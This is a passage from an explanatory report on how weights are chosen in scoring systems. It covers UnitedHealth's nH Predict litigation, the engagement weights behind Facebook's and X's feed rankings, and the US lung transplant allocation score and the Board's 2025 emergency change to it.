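One case is hard to reconcile with the company's account. STAT reporters Ross and Herman obtained records in which a naviHealth medical director cited a predicted stay of 16.6 days in arguing that a patient no longer met Medicare's criteria. Payment was denied two days later. The patient's insurer was another naviHealth client, Security Health Plan, and the director may have cited the prediction without relying on it.

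UnitedHealth has a stronger case on the purpose of these reviews. Congress created Medicare Advantage partly to control costs, and an insurer that never questioned a long stay would pay for care that some patients no longer needed. Predicted length of stay is a sensible way to choose which cases to review first, but using it becomes harder to defend once staff lose their jobs for reaching a different answer.

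### The Lokken case

Gene Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to the insurance critic Wendell Potter (2026) in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. Lokken's estate and several other patients or their families allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of physicians. Most of them say coverage ended after roughly 8 to 19 days. They hope to represent a much larger class of members, but we can't tell from their cases alone how the company treated that class.

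On 13 February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two proceed, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the implied duty of good faith and fair dealing. UnitedHealth's plan documents had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims, and a court can check whether the company kept that promise without deciding whether anyone needed more care. The case may therefore end without a ruling on whether a 1 percent target was medically defensible.

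On 9 March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota decided which documents UnitedHealth must give the plaintiffs (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026).

| Material | Must UnitedHealth produce it? |
|---|---|
| nH Predict's design goals and expected benefits, and whether the designers meant it to supplant physicians' decisions | Yes |
| Its source code, data, rules and medical guidelines | No |
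| Evaluation, pay and disciplinary records for care coordinators and medical directors, from November 2017 | Yes |
| Projected savings on post-acute care from buying naviHealth | Yes |
| General figures for the value, revenue and profits of the business | No |
| Records of the internal AI review board's oversight of nH Predict | Yes |

The source code might show why nH Predict estimated a 20-day stay for a patient. The staff records are more useful for testing STAT's account, because they could show what happened to a coordinator who let that patient stay 25 days. The court left open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

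UnitedHealth had produced more than 5,500 documents by February 2026, but the public filings reveal little of their contents. The court accepted the company's evidence that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation facilities or long-term acute care hospitals. According to the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), UnitedHealth first denied having a "Responsible AI Board", then acknowledged that one existed under another name.

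In August, UnitedHealth Group asked in *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which bars damages that would in effect replace a price a regulator has approved. The plaintiffs, who say members overpaid for reviews they did not receive, opposed the request a week later. Their motion to represent all affected members is due by 31 December 2026. Under the timetable in Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the case should be ready for trial in December 2027.

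### The Senate report and Medicare's rules

In October 2024, majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published their own investigation, *Refusal of Recovery*. It covered UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which together insure 60 percent of Medicare Advantage members, according to LeadingAge's *Senate Report on MA Plans Reveals Troubling Data*. The Lokken plaintiffs cite its finding that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care rose from 8.7 percent in 2019 to 22.7 percent in 2022, and they blame nH Predict for the increase.

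The figures are weak evidence for that claim. Axios' *Senate report hits Medicare Advantage plans* (2024) describes the rising rates as denials of prior authorisation, but the reported target applied to patients already in a nursing home. The subcommittee also looked at the two types of facility for which the court accepted that naviHealth does not use the tool. UnitedHealthcare was also automating other parts of its process during the same years.

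More recently, the health department's inspector general found that Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12 percent of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities. Rates among insurers ranged from 0.4 to 23 percent, and Healthcare Dive reports that UnitedHealth's was among the highest. Differences between members might explain part of that range, but probably not all of it, since every insurer is supposed to apply the same Medicare test.

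The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, issued tighter rules in April 2023 that took effect in 2024. Insurers must follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria and consider each patient's medical history, physician's recommendations and clinical notes. In February 2024, CMS explained that an insurer may use an algorithm to predict a length of stay, but it may not end coverage on the prediction alone, and it must reassess the patient before it stops paying. CMS proposed further safeguards on AI that November but left them out of the final rule it issued in April 2025.

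It is less clear that this guidance would stop a staff target. A coordinator worried about the target could refer a patient on day 18, and a physician could then do the individual reassessment that CMS requires. An inspector who read only that patient's file might find nothing wrong. To detect the target's influence, the inspector would also need the coordinators' performance reviews, or a comparison of how often they referred patients just before the predicted date.

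### How many denials were wrong?

The complaint alleges that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate and that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. Potter explains that the error rate is the share of challenged denials that were reversed. When UnitedHealth asked what supported these allegations, the plaintiffs named STAT's reporting, three former employees, the Senate investigation and consultations with more than 150 people who believed naviHealth had denied their claims. In the same answer, which is attached to the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), the plaintiffs also complained that UnitedHealth had not yet supplied the evidence they needed.

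Potter reports that insurers denied 3.2 million requests across Medicare Advantage in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12 percent of those denials and won more than 80 percent of the appeals. *Variation in medical claim denials* gives lower reversal rates for Medicare Advantage claims, between 58.5 and 63.6 percent depending on the type of service. Neither set of figures is specific to nursing homes or to nH Predict.

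Even an accurate reversal rate would not be the model's error rate. nH Predict estimates days, and its estimates could be exactly right on average while a manager's use of them led to many wrongful denials, as in the example of the 100 patients. A denial can also be reversed because of new medical records rather than a mistake in the original decision.

The people who appeal are not a random sample of those denied. Suppose 1,000 denials lead to 120 appeals and 96 reversals, close to the national figures, and that the reviewers are always right. If every patient was equally likely to appeal, about 800 of the denials were wrong. But 300 wrong denials would produce the same totals if 32 percent of the wrongly denied patients appealed and only 3.4 percent of the others did. Patients with strong cases and determined relatives are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate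 higher than the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. Some of the sickest patients may be unable to appeal, which would have the opposite effect. Without knowing who appeals, we can conclude from these totals only that between 96 and 976 of the 1,000 denials were wrong.

The complaint's 0.2 percent figure is more relevant to the company's incentives. An insurer that expects almost nobody to appeal has little financial reason to avoid wrongful denials. To estimate how many denials are wrongful, independent physicians would have to review a random sample, including denials that nobody challenged. UnitedHealth says it has agreed or offered to give the plaintiffs a sample of members' records, which could make such a review possible if the sample is random.

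## Ranking posts on Facebook and X: product teams choose the weights

Nobody reviews the order of posts on Facebook or X before a user sees them, whereas a care coordinator at naviHealth could read a patient's notes and decide to miss the target. Software sorts the feed each time someone opens the app, using weights that a product team has chosen, so changing one weight rearranges millions of feeds. Much of what outsiders know about Facebook's weights comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed in 2021. X has published an incomplete set of its weights.

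### From predicted reactions to a score

For each post that could appear in a feed, a model predicts the probability that this particular user will like it, reply to it, share it, hide it and so on. Meta, Facebook's owner, says its system considers thousands of signals to make such predictions. The software then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (w_like × p_like) + (w_reply × p_reply) + (w_hide × p_hide) + …

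A Mintlify guide to X's code shows this calculation, with negative weights for unwelcome reactions such as blocking the author. If weights are points, the score is the number of points the post is expected to earn from this user. The objective is to show the posts with the highest scores, and the weights set how many points each reaction is worth. There is no fixed threshold, because posts are ranked against each other and the cut-off is wherever the user stops scrolling.

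Suppose two posts could appear in a user's feed, a cousin's holiday photo and a stranger's political argument. The model predicts a 20 percent chance that the user will like the photo and a 1 percent chance that they will reply to it. For the argument, it predicts a 5 percent chance of a like and a 4 percent chance of a reply. A like is worth 1 point.

| Points for a reply | Photo's score | Argument's score | Shown first |
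|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.13 | Photo |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Tie |
| 30 | 0.50 | 1.25 | Argument |

The predictions are the same in every row and, as with the bank's payments, a better model would not settle which row to choose. Calibration still matters because the software multiplies probabilities by weights. A model that predicts twice as many replies as people write has the same effect as doubling the weight on replies.

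### Facebook's points for a meaningful interaction

Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook fell through 2017, and its staff never fully worked out why. In January 2018 the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, between friends and family. According to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), this replaced helping people find relevant content as the product managers' goal. Zuckerberg said research had found passive viewing worse for well-being than contact with other people, and predicted that time spent on Facebook would fall. An internal training video added the business reason that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

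Staff had just over a month to decide how much each kind of interaction should count. In *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz describes an internal note containing the scale they produced.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 (30 according to Hagey and Horwitz) |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

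Facebook then multiplied the points by a number that depended on the relationship, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different words or similar units, so "You are a complete idiot" qualified. That comment would have been worth 9 points from a stranger, compared with 0.3 for a stranger's like.

Facebook based the weights partly on research. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also ran experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write. A weight based on those experiments reflects what keeps people posting, which may not be what they find meaningful. Many users surveyed cared little about having their posts reshared, yet Facebook counted a bare reshare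 as five likes. Facebook did not invite the public to set the weights, unlike a later consultation on American lung transplants.

Neither Metz nor Hagey and Horwitz say who approved the points. Zuckerberg set the goal, and later decisions showed that he could block changes to the ranking. A company spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was based on "significant" research and that Facebook had run three tests of the scale, at various strengths, on some users before the launch. She also said the change was not radical, since the ranking already took likes, comments and shares into account.

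By the company's own measures, the change slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but a 2019 research note quoted by Metz lists time spent looking at the News Feed among the measures that rose during 2018.

### What the data scientists found, and what they could change

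Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018 and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that its most divisive material was spreading furthest. One post about white people had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed had its own traffic to protect, but a Facebook researcher then found a similar pattern among 13 other popular publishers and domains, whose posts got more clicks when they had more negative comments.

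Political parties also adapted. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had taken its posts from half negative to 80 percent negative. These reports come from the parties themselves, and a party has reasons to blame Facebook for its attacks on opponents. Facebook spokesman Andy Stone pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed. That is a fair answer to the claim that Facebook created the divisions, but the data scientists claimed only that the weights rewarded people for exploiting them.

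They focused on a part of the formula called "downstream MSI", which raised a post's score if the model predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. A post could therefore rank highly for one user because people that user had never met might react to it. The outcomes of this and other proposals varied.

| Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Reduce downstream MSI for civic and health posts | Adopted in spring 2020, after tests showed less false content |
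| Extend the reduction to other subjects | Zuckerberg allowed tests but opposed a broad launch in April 2020 |
| Give angry, "wow" and "haha" reactions less weight than others | Dropped at the last minute in 2019 |
| Remove the angry button | Not adopted |
| Give angry reactions no weight | Adopted in September 2020 |

Anna Stepanov, who led the team behind the second proposal, wrote after meeting Zuckerberg, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." This condition made the objective very hard to correct, because MSI counted comments and reshares whether or not they did harm, so a change that prevented harmful reshares was likely to lower it. A product team that judges a new objective by its score on the old one will usually keep the old one. To judge the proposal fairly, Facebook needed a measure independent of MSI, such as its surveys of what users thought of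 their feeds.

Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of the ranking, said that people will exploit any optimisation and that Facebook had an integrity team to deal with this. In August 2021 the company announced it was expanding tests that ranked political posts with less emphasis on the chance of a comment or share. Backstrom said the drawbacks of engagement measures outweighed their benefits on sensitive subjects, which is close to what the data scientists had argued two years earlier.

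### The price of an angry face

The weight on the angry reaction is the most clearly documented. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that Facebook valued every emoji reaction at five likes in 2017, on the theory that choosing one took more effort and showed a stronger response. Facebook cut the figure to four in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020. That September, it set the angry reaction to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two.

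By 2019 Facebook's researchers had found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. The proposal to treat emojis differently failed that year because, a staff member wrote, "the voice of caution won out". Some employees thought anger might be essential to protests against corrupt governments. When Facebook finally chose between 0 and 0.5 points, staff asked the communications department which would be "more externally defendable", according to a document Metz quotes.

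The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defended the original weight, arguing that a rarer emoji is a sign of stronger interest. It also noted that people used "love" far more than "angry". In 2020 users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. At five points each, the angry clicks would have added up to about 2 billion points a week and the loves to 55 billion. But posts are ranked against each other, so a reaction that is rare overall can still raise the posts that attract most of it.

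After Facebook cut the weight to zero, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity did not change. This suggests the company had kept the weight for years without gaining anything. The same may not be true of comments and reshares, which carried up to 30 points and which Facebook had introduced MSI to encourage.

Other weights could make the company's own safeguards ineffective. Live video could be weighted up to 600 times as heavily as other posts. A typical post scored a few hundred, but a data scientist discovered in 2019 that scores had no upper limit and a few reached a billion. Facebook demoted some harmful posts by halving their scores. Halving would move a post with 400 points well down the feed, but a post with a billion points would still have 500 million and stay at the top.

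### What X has published

Twitter published its ranking weights in 2023, under Elon Musk's ownership. Dataconomy reports that a reply was worth 27 reposts and a reply that the author answered was worth 75. Other accounts put a plain reply at 13.5. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted that Twitter had changed the file once since releasing it. It also reported that a prediction of negative feedback, such as "not interested in this tweet", carried a high weight.

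The company, by then called X, released a new version of the code in January 2026 without the weights, citing "security reasons". Musk promised an update every four weeks, according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*. The update of 15 May still did not include the weights. Roberg (2026), in *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile*, found the names of more than sixty settings in the code but no file that gave their values. In July, Musk promised to open the whole codebase, as Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*.

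X published the weights on 13 August 2026. Its head of product, Keith Coleman, said that engineers would consider code changes submitted by outsiders, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The main values listed by Social Media Today are given here, along with their equivalents in likes.

| Predicted reaction | Weight | Equivalent in likes |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 | 40 |
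| Reply, quote or share by private message | 5 | 10 |
| Following the author | 4 | 8 |
| Repost | 1 | 2 |
| Like | 0.5 | 1 |
| Blocking the author | −31 | −62 |
| "Not interested" | −43 | −86 |
| Muting the author | −59 | −118 |
| Reporting the post | −234 | −468 |

Counting only likes and replies, these weights give the holiday photo from the earlier example a score of 0.15 and the political argument 0.225. The argument no longer scores higher if the user is even 0.18 percentage points more likely to tap "not interested" on it than on the photo. The order can therefore depend on how well the model estimates very small probabilities.

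X keeps adjusting the weights. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, from around the start of December, a user named Peter Mick who follows the code reports that the "not interested" weight had moved in four steps from −43.2 in August to −55.72. The weight on a like was by then 0.708. Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, and one "not interested" now cancels about 79 likes, down from 86 in August. Mick describes the penalty as having grown, which is true in points and compared with the previous week.

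Anyone can therefore inspect the weights X publishes, but outsiders cannot confirm a real post's score, because the public code comes with a small demonstration model and X has not released the larger one it uses. Onyx Digital Intelligence points out in *Excluded to reduce gameability* (2026) that without the larger model, outsiders also cannot check whether the released code matches the live feed. X also withholds the instructions for some of its spam classifiers so that people cannot game them. Mick found that X labels posts that fish for replies and says it stops counting predicted replies to them, but the public code omits the final switch for this rule. Facebook publishes less, and Merrill and Oremus reported in 2021 that it did not disclose its weights at all.

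### Do people want what they engage with?

Product teams often defend these formulas by saying that engagement reveals what users want. Some evidence supports this. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, 2022) describes a 2018 presentation in which a Facebook employee said that people preferred ranked feeds to chronological ones and that use dropped immediately wherever Facebook switched ranking off. Surveys of what users want have their own weaknesses, since people may report the reading preferences they wish they had instead of their actual ones.

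Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of evidence in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they showed 806 Twitter users tweets from their own ranked feeds and the latest tweets from accounts they followed, and asked how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see it. Of the political tweets the ranking selected, 62 percent expressed anger and 46 percent expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 52 and 38 percent of those in the chronological feed. Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but they did not prefer the political tweets the ranking selected.

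So the defence is fairly strong for a feed as a whole but weak for politics. When the researchers re-sorted the tweets by each user's stated preferences, anger and hostility fell, but the feed may also have tilted towards opinions the user already held. A team that ranked by stated preferences instead of engagement would still have to decide whether that tilt was acceptable. The study looked at each feed at a single point in time, so it can't show whether people would be happier with the re-sorted version after several months.

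Later experiments changed the feeds people actually used. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) reordered the X feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 American presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, and the software showed some participants more of these posts and others fewer. Participants felt warmer towards the opposing party when they saw fewer such posts and colder when they saw more. The shift was small, just over 2 points on a 100-point scale, but the reordering lasted only ten days.

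Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026) assigned nearly 5,000 American users to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one increased engagement and made some political opinions more conservative. Switching the other way had no comparable effect, partly because people kept following the activist accounts that the ranked feed had led them to. A product team that treats those follows as the user's own preference is therefore partly measuring the effects of its earlier ranking.

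Engagement is ambiguous even without such influence from the feed. Economists infer preferences from choices between known options, but someone who replies to an insulting post hasn't chosen to see more like it. Zuckerberg once encouraged users to tap the angry face to show dislike, when the software counted that tap as a reason to show them more. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a Stanford-led study which found that X's feed still wrongly treats outrage as interest.

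The "not interested" button avoids this ambiguity, since a user who taps it has stated a preference. X's formula already includes that signal, so the remaining dispute is about how many likes it should cancel, which can't be determined from click data. The Knight First Amendment Institute argued in 2023 that platforms should offer users more explicit controls over their feeds. Users could reasonably choose the number for their own feeds, although one user's choice would not stop parties and publishers from writing for everyone else's.

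## Lung allocation in the United States: weights set by consultation, then changed by a board

Software ranks Americans waiting for a lung transplant by a weighted sum, much as X ranks posts. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), the national body that writes the rules for sharing donated organs, published the weights before using them and asked patients, clinicians and the public what mattered most. In November 2025, its Board of Directors raised one of the weights in an emergency vote, without first seeking public comment and against the advice of its Lung Transplantation Committee.

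### What goes into the score

When a donor's lungs become available, the software gives each compatible candidate a Composite Allocation Score from 0 to 100 and ranks them from highest to lowest. A regional organ procurement organisation then offers the lungs to each candidate's hospital in that order until one accepts. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) explained the five parts of the score to the Board.

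| Part | What the rating measures | Weight at launch | Weight since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | Predicted days alive over the next year without a transplant | 25% | 23.6% |
| Post-transplant survival | Predicted days alive over the five years after a transplant | 25% | 23.6% |
| Candidate biology | How few donors suit the candidate's blood type, antibodies and height (equal thirds) | 15% | 14.2% |
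| Patient access | Being under 18 (20 points at launch) or having donated an organ (5 points) | 25% | 23.6% |
| Placement efficiency | Distance between the donor's hospital and the candidate's | 10% | 15% |

The two survival estimates, which make up half of the score, are its only predictions about the patient. The other half comes from facts such as birth date, blood type or distance, so a better survival model would not change it.

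Each part has a rating scale from 0 to 100, and the software multiplies the rating by the weight. A candidate with a waiting-list rating of 75.608 gets 25 percent of that, or 18.902 points. The shape of a scale is a value judgement too. Every extra predicted day after a transplant earns the same number of points, while a day on the waiting list counts for more when the patient has few left. The committee reasoned that losing one day removes a quarter of the remaining chance of an offer for someone who can wait four days, but only 1 percent for someone who can wait 100.

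A hospital that thinks the score is wrong for its patient can ask a review board for an exception on any part of the score except placement efficiency.

### What the old rules valued

Before March 2023, the software sorted candidates into 36 classes by distance, age and blood type, and used medical need only to rank candidates within a class. For an adult donor's lungs, a critically ill patient 251 nautical miles away ranked below a much healthier one just inside the 250-mile limit. The software measured medical need with the lung allocation score (LAS), which combined predicted survival with and without a transplant and gave twice as much weight to survival without one.

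Nobody had ever written down how many miles a point of LAS was worth. Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, worked it out from the rankings. The idea is the one Yamin and colleagues applied to chatbots, except that here the "chooser" was a program following fixed rules. The researchers took 6,466 ranked lists for adult donors from 2018, with about 400 candidates on each, and searched for the formula that made those rankings most probable:

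score = 0.040 × LAS − 0.007 × distance ± 1.008 for blood type − 1.601 if under 12

Distance is in nautical miles, and the blood-type term is positive if the candidate's type is identical to the donor's and negative otherwise. An adult with an LAS of 50 who is 200 miles away and has the donor's blood type scores 2.0 − 1.4 + 1.008 = 1.608. An adult with the same blood type and an LAS of 90 who is 251 miles away scores 2.851 and ranks higher, although the old rules offered the lungs to the closer patient. The formula is therefore an approximation, but its rankings had a correlation of over 90 percent with the real ones.

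To compare the factors, Stewart and colleagues multiplied each coefficient by the full range of values in the data. Distance could move a score by 30.9 points, LAS by 3.8, blood type by 2.0 and age by 1.6, which gave distance 81 percent of the total. That share depends heavily on including candidates up to 4,415 miles away. If the range stopped at 1,000 miles, distance's share would be about 48 percent. The ratio between two coefficients is a more stable measure because it doesn't depend on the range. Under the old rules, one point of LAS offset 5.7 miles of distance.

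### Turning comparisons into weights

To find out whether people agreed with those priorities, OPTN ran a public exercise from 31 August to 1 October 2020 using the *analytic hierarchy process*, a method developed by Thomas Saaty. Participants compared six goals two at a time, 15 pairs in all, and rated each pair on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (one goal overwhelmingly more important).

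For example, an imaginary respondent compares only three goals. She considers priority for children twice as important as waiting-list survival and six times as important as efficiency. She considers waiting-list survival four times as important as efficiency. Each row of the table compares one goal with each of the three, and the reverse comparisons are reciprocals.

| | Children | Waiting-list survival | Efficiency | Geometric mean | Weight |
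|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2.29 | 59% |
| Waiting-list survival | 1/2 | 1 | 4 | 1.26 | 32% |
| Efficiency | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.35 | 9% |

The geometric mean is the cube root of the three entries multiplied together. Dividing each mean by their total, 3.90, gives the weights. Her answers are slightly inconsistent, since two times four is eight and she said six, so the weights are a compromise between them. For larger tables, analysts usually calculate the matrix's principal eigenvector instead. With three goals, both methods give the same weights.

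The exercise did not tell respondents how much of each goal was at stake. Someone who said survival was four times as important as efficiency could have meant a day of life or a year, and ten miles or a thousand. According to OPTN (2020), a committee member who saw the results converted into miles found them unsettling and would have answered differently if the questions had included numbers. Staff had considered a discrete choice experiment, in which people choose between detailed scenarios, but thought it worked less well with patients.

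### Who answered, and where they disagreed

OPTN promoted the exercise to patient groups, professional societies, procurement organisations and its own regional meetings, and received 196 responses. When a committee member asked whether so few people could represent the community, staff replied that this was not a formal opinion survey and that having informed participants mattered more than having many. That is a fair defence of using the answers as advice, but not of treating the resulting percentages as the public's view. Some patients found the task distressing and said they felt they were playing God.

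Overall, respondents favoured children, survival both on the waiting list and after transplant, and patients who are hard to match. They ranked efficiency and priority for past organ donors lower, except for respondents who worked at procurement organisations. The Lung Committee did the same exercise, and staff converted both sets of weights, along with the old rules, into nautical miles.

| Equivalent distance in nautical miles | Old rules | Public exercise | Committee |
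|---|---|---|---|
| One day less of predicted survival on the waiting list | 1.2 | 27.2 | 47 |
| One day more of predicted survival after transplant | 0.6 | 29.5 | 16.9 |
| Antibodies that rule out 99.99% of donors | 0 | 3,275 | 3,960 |

The committee and the public both thought the old rules gave far too much weight to distance, but they disagreed about survival. The committee valued a day on the waiting list 2.8 times as highly as a day after transplant, while the public valued them about equally. Part of that gap may come from the question, which defined post-transplant survival as one year. Nearly all recipients live that long, so committee members saw little reason to weight it heavily, and they said they would have answered differently about long-term survival. Many of the public's written comments were about longer survival.

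### From preferences to percentages

The committee had the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which analyses American transplant data, simulate the effects of various weights rather than simply adopting either set. In the simulated policies closest to the public's answers, efficiency had a weight of only 6 percent and priority for children 31 percent. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology then used machine learning on the simulation data to map the trade-offs between goals. They found, for example, that raising the weight for children above 30 percent would not benefit children further.

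Meanwhile, the registry reported that it could predict five-year survival about as reliably as one-year survival. The committee switched to the five-year measure, which addressed one of the public's complaints, and ordered another round of simulations.

| Policy | Waiting-list deaths | Median distance (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 435 | 195 |
| Equal survival weights, efficiency 10% | 260 | 353 |
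| Equal survival weights, efficiency 15% | 269 | 283 |
| Equal survival weights, efficiency 20% | 280 | 236 |
| Waiting-list survival weighted double, efficiency 10% | 231 | 345 |

The committee chose the policy in the second row. It accepted 29 more simulated deaths on the waiting list than under the policy in the last row, to give the two survival measures equal weight, as the public had. The share of recipients who died within two years of a transplant was nearly the same under both policies (23.4 and 23.7 percent), so the case for equal weights depends on benefits after the first two years.

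The table also shows the effect of the change the Board would make four years later. In the simulation, raising the weight on efficiency from 10 to 15 percent shortened the median distance by 70 miles and added nine deaths.

Other weights came from negotiation. In an informal poll in October 2020, 10 of 15 committee members wanted to drop the points for past organ donors, partly because such donors rarely need a lung. After OPTN consulted its committees for other organs about a common approach, the final score kept 5 percent for past donors. The public could comment on the whole proposal from 3 August to 30 September 2021, and it went to the Board that December.

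### After the launch

The score came into use in March 2023, and transplants for people with blood type O soon fell unexpectedly. These patients can receive lungs only from type O donors, whose lungs can go to patients of any type. The old rules had favoured candidates with the donor's own blood type, which kept many type O lungs for type O patients. Neeraj Sinha, who works for an OPTN member institution, writes in a public comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* that the simulations had underestimated the effect of removing that preference. In September 2023 OPTN gave type O candidates the full 5 points for blood type, and their transplant rate improved. OPTN did this by changing the rating scale, so the change did not appear in the published weights.

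Outcomes for the waiting list as a whole improved after the change. Respiratory Therapy (2025) reported a conference study in which candidates had a lower risk of dying or leaving the list than under the old rules, with the largest benefit for the sickest. A February 2026 review, *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, found that fewer people died on the waiting list and that short-term survival after transplant did not fall. It also found higher transplant rates, whereas the simulations had predicted lower ones. These are comparisons of patients before and after the change, so other developments in transplant medicine may explain some of the improvement.

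The review found that type O patients were still at a disadvantage. In October 2025 the committee proposed changing how the score treated blood type. In its new simulations, a higher weight on blood type left total deaths and travel distance stable (OPTN, 2025). Within six weeks the Board had voted to reduce that weight instead.

### Organs that skip the list

The Board was responding to an analysis by the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN. HRSA had found that procurement organisations were more often skipping patients on the ranked list to give lungs to someone further down. This happened with about 15 percent of lungs in 2024, and the rise coincided with the introduction of the new score.

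HRSA suspected that the lists had become too complicated to work through. Because the score gave distance less weight, the first 25 places on a typical list now held candidates from about 15 transplant programmes, up from about 8. After the first hour, each candidate's hospital gets 30 minutes to respond, so reaching the twentieth place can take some 11 hours. A procurement organisation in a hurry might go straight to a hospital it expects to accept. HRSA's best evidence was that compliance had fallen more in the Northeast and Midwest, where the new score changed allocation most, than in the West, where it changed little.

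OPTN (2025) recorded the committee's doubts in its summary of a meeting on 30 October. Most departures happened near the top of the list, before staff had contacted many hospitals. Some came after a hospital had accepted lungs and then refused them just before surgery, leaving no time to start again. A few procurement organisations accounted for most cases, so members wanted OPTN's compliance committee to deal with those organisations directly. They also wanted OPTN to introduce efficiency measures that the Board had already approved, such as better filters for offers a hospital would never accept. Some of these measures were waiting for clearance from another federal office.

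### Twelve votes for no change

On 16 October the Board asked for proposals. On 7 November the committee's chair, Matthew Hartwig, warned the Board that more weight on efficiency could mean more deaths on the waiting list (OPTN, 2025). The Board still wanted a proposal in time for its meeting on 20 November.

The committee met on 17 November to consider three new distance scales, each with its own weight. OPTN (2025) records that twelve members recommended no change until they had monitored the trend for longer, and it records no member choosing any of the scales. The vice chair then asked which scale they would pick if the Board insisted on one. Nine chose a weight of 15 percent with a scale that falls to a quarter of its maximum between 400 and 1,000 miles, and three abstained.

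In simulations, that option shortened the median journey by about 100 miles. Deaths rose slightly, within the margin of error, and children and short candidates did slightly worse. The median number of programmes in the first 25 places fell from 16 to 14. If staff skipped the list because of the number of programmes, this would undo only about a quarter of the increase since 2023.

The Board approved a weight of 15 percent by 30 votes to 2. According to the Board's summary (OPTN, 2025), the committee had "unanimously expressed discomfort" with changing the system at that time, and departures from the list had already fallen nearly to their level before the new score was introduced. Some Board members doubted that the fall would outlast the scrutiny that had apparently caused it. They also discussed what the decision would mean for similar scores for other organs, which OPTN had put on hold.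 At the committee's meeting, HRSA had also said that OPTN now faced legal liability over departures from the list, and that the cost was diverting money from patients.

It is unclear how free the Board was to decide otherwise. HRSA told the committee in October that it would not dictate a policy but wanted the problem dealt with soon. By February 2026, OPTN (2026) was describing the emergency action as a response to a HRSA directive.

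### Five points, and who gives them up

The Board took the extra five points proportionally from the other weights, multiplying each by 85/90. Two invented candidates illustrate the effect. Their efficiency ratings are written as fractions of the maximum and held fixed.

| | Other points before | Efficiency rating | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.2 | 60 + 2 = 62 | 56.7 + 3 = 59.7 |
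| B | 55 | 0.6 | 55 + 6 = 61 | 51.9 + 9 = 60.9 |

A ranks ahead of B before the change and behind B after it, though neither patient's health has changed. B trails by 5 points on the other factors but is at a hospital closer to the donor. Before the change, that closeness could make up for a deficit of 4 points, and afterwards for a deficit of about 6.4. The weight on efficiency rose by half, but its value relative to the other points rose by 59 percent because those points shrank. In reality the ratings changed too, since the new distance scale was introduced with the new weight.

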